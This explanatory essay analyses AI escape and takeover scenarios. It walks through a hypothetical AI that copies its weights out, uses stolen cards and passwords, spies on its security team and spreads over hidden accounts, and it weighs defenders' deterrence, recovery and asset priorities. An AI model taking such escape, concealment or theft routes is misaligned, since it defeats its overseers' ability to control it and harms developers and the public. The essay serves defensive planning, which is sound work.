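At nine on a Monday morning, an AI starts copying its weights from its developer's data centre to 64 chips it has rented with a stolen card. The 1.5-terabyte file takes 20 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. By 9:40 the AI has also put a second copy in an online storage account under another name and taken 200 of the developer's passwords.

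In the first version, the developer's staff notice the transfer at ten. The cloud company closes the account by eleven, which stops the copy on the rented chips. The staff change all 200 passwords that day. They don't find the storage account, so the AI's copying is irreversible even though they responded within an hour. But the stored file is harmless until somebody runs it, unless the AI left behind a small program that can rent new machines and load it. The AI has no income and no human helpers, and the defenders know to look for more copies.

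In the second version, nobody investigates the alert for 30 days. The AI doubles its number of chips every week, partly by hijacking them and partly by renting them with money it earns:

64 × 2^(30/7) ≈ 1,250 chips

These chips are spread over dozens of accounts in several countries, and two people hired by the AI have bought servers for it. It also used the stolen passwords to read the security team's messages, so it knows which accounts the team is likely to find.

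When the defenders finally act, they shut down 90% of the AI's chips in a day, leaving about 125. If the AI can keep doubling its chips every week, it will be back to 1,250 in a little over three weeks. The defenders can repeat the operation, but the AI will probably have learned how they found the other chips.

A month undetected gives this AI a good chance of surviving, but to win, it would still need much more time or something that disables the defenders. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. At the same pace, the AI would need more than seven further weeks to reach 200,000 chips, and their power draw of about 280 megawatts would be very hard to hide.

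### Would the defenders' advantages be enough?

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that AI systems wouldn't need to be cleverer than humans to defeat them. They could win through numbers. Karnofsky assumes that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then run it for:

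10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each, a workforce equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could use their earnings to rent more machines and run more copies.

Karnofsky accepts that humans could shut down most AI systems by attacking a few sites with many servers. The AIs would therefore need a "headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. A human ally could own it, so it would look like an ordinary business. By the time governments understood what it was, it might be strong enough that they would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

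The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that AI systems throughout the world would cooperate against humans, including many that people were relying on for help. Karnofsky starts from this assumption and doesn't try to prove it. The number of AI systems that would join the misaligned AI matters more than the total number in existence. If only one developer's model is misaligned, most of the world's chips and other AI systems remain on the defenders' side. But if millions of offices use that model, or if other models have learned the same aims, the defenders could lose much of their advantage in numbers.

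*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. A very advanced AI might easily beat anyone who had only today's models, yet have no decisive advantage over an opponent with a slightly less advanced AI. The paper is about rival countries, but the point also applies to an escaped copy of an AI if the defenders are willing to risk using the original, which the developer still has.

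Writers who expect attackers to have the advantage often point out that an AI needs only one route to victory, while defenders have to block them all. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 65%. But each route may have several steps, and the AI has to complete every one. If a route has ten independent steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole route succeeds only 35% of the time. Defenders can often lower the AI's chances by adding steps, such as requiring a second person's approval or keeping important equipment offline.

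Defenders could also discourage a first strike by making sure that they can hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the calculation for nuclear weapons. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the opponent's ability to retaliate, V the value of winning and D the damage from retaliation. Leaving aside the attacker's other costs, striking is worthwhile only if:

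V > (1 − π)D ÷ π

To justify the strike, the prize has to be worth only a ninth of the damage if the strike has a 90% chance of preventing retaliation, but nine times the damage if the chance is 10%. The paper argues that this protection would disappear in a race between countries to build AGI, because the winner would dominate its rivals too completely for them to retaliate. That argument assumes the winner would have a decisive lead, which *Against racing to AGI* questions.

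Deterring an AI could be harder than deterring a government, even if the defenders can retaliate. An AI whose developer is about to replace it has little to lose, and one with hidden copies may not care if the defenders destroy the copies they can find. Backup shutdown systems would still be useful, because they could stop such an AI even if they didn't deter it.

### Failing and trying again

If a copy of the weights survives a failed attack, the AI may attack again. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 20 attempts would give it a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

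This assumes that neither side learns. If the defenders fix the weaknesses that each attempt exposes, so that the AI's chance of success halves every time, its total chance never rises above about 10%, no matter how many attempts it makes. But the AI also learns from its failures. If its improvements cancel out the defenders', each attempt keeps its 5% chance, and the AI will almost certainly succeed eventually.

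A failed attack would also warn governments. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. To avoid giving this warning, an AI might forgo small attacks and wait to make one large one, though it would then have to get everything right without practice.

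The defenders have an advantage if the AI's copies can survive only as stored files. A stored copy can't learn from a failed attack unless another copy updates it, so it becomes outdated. If the AI also has hidden compute, it can study each failed attack before trying again. Finding a small group of hidden chips may therefore help the defenders much more than the value of the chips suggests.

### What to guard first

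Defenders should probably protect their own means of response first. These include the systems that monitor AI, the switches that can stop it, secure communications, clean backups and the people authorized to order a shutdown. Losing any of them could make every other loss last longer. They are also fairly cheap to protect compared with a power grid, because defenders can often keep a spare offline. The spare should not depend on the same network, supplier or AI as the original.

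Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a similar approach for competition between countries. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for fast-changing military uses of AI by its opponents, so that it can avoid disaster whoever gets ahead. They compare this to the Cold War, when each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack. Against a misaligned AI, the main benefit would be surviving the first strike, since deterrence might fail.

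The weights of the most capable models are the next priority for protection, because an AI can use a copy repeatedly, and defenders can never be sure they have deleted it. Keys that can create other keys, such as the signing key that OpenAI's agents stole, deserve similar protection.

After that, defenders need good records of who controls large numbers of chips, since finding the machines is the hard step in taking back compute.

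The threshold model gives a rough way to compare prevention with recovery. If the AI seizes assets at the same rate as the defenders recover them (a = r), it needs 50% of the assets to win. Halving a or doubling r raises this threshold to 67%, so defenders can choose whichever is easier. But a first strike may damage their ability to recover, as in the two-week loss of communications, so measures that still work after a successful attack are worth more than the formula implies.

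Office computers and most company bank accounts can come lower on the list, because their owners can usually replace what they lose before the loss affects the wider conflict. This ranking is only about winning the conflict and is not a basis for deciding whose life to protect.
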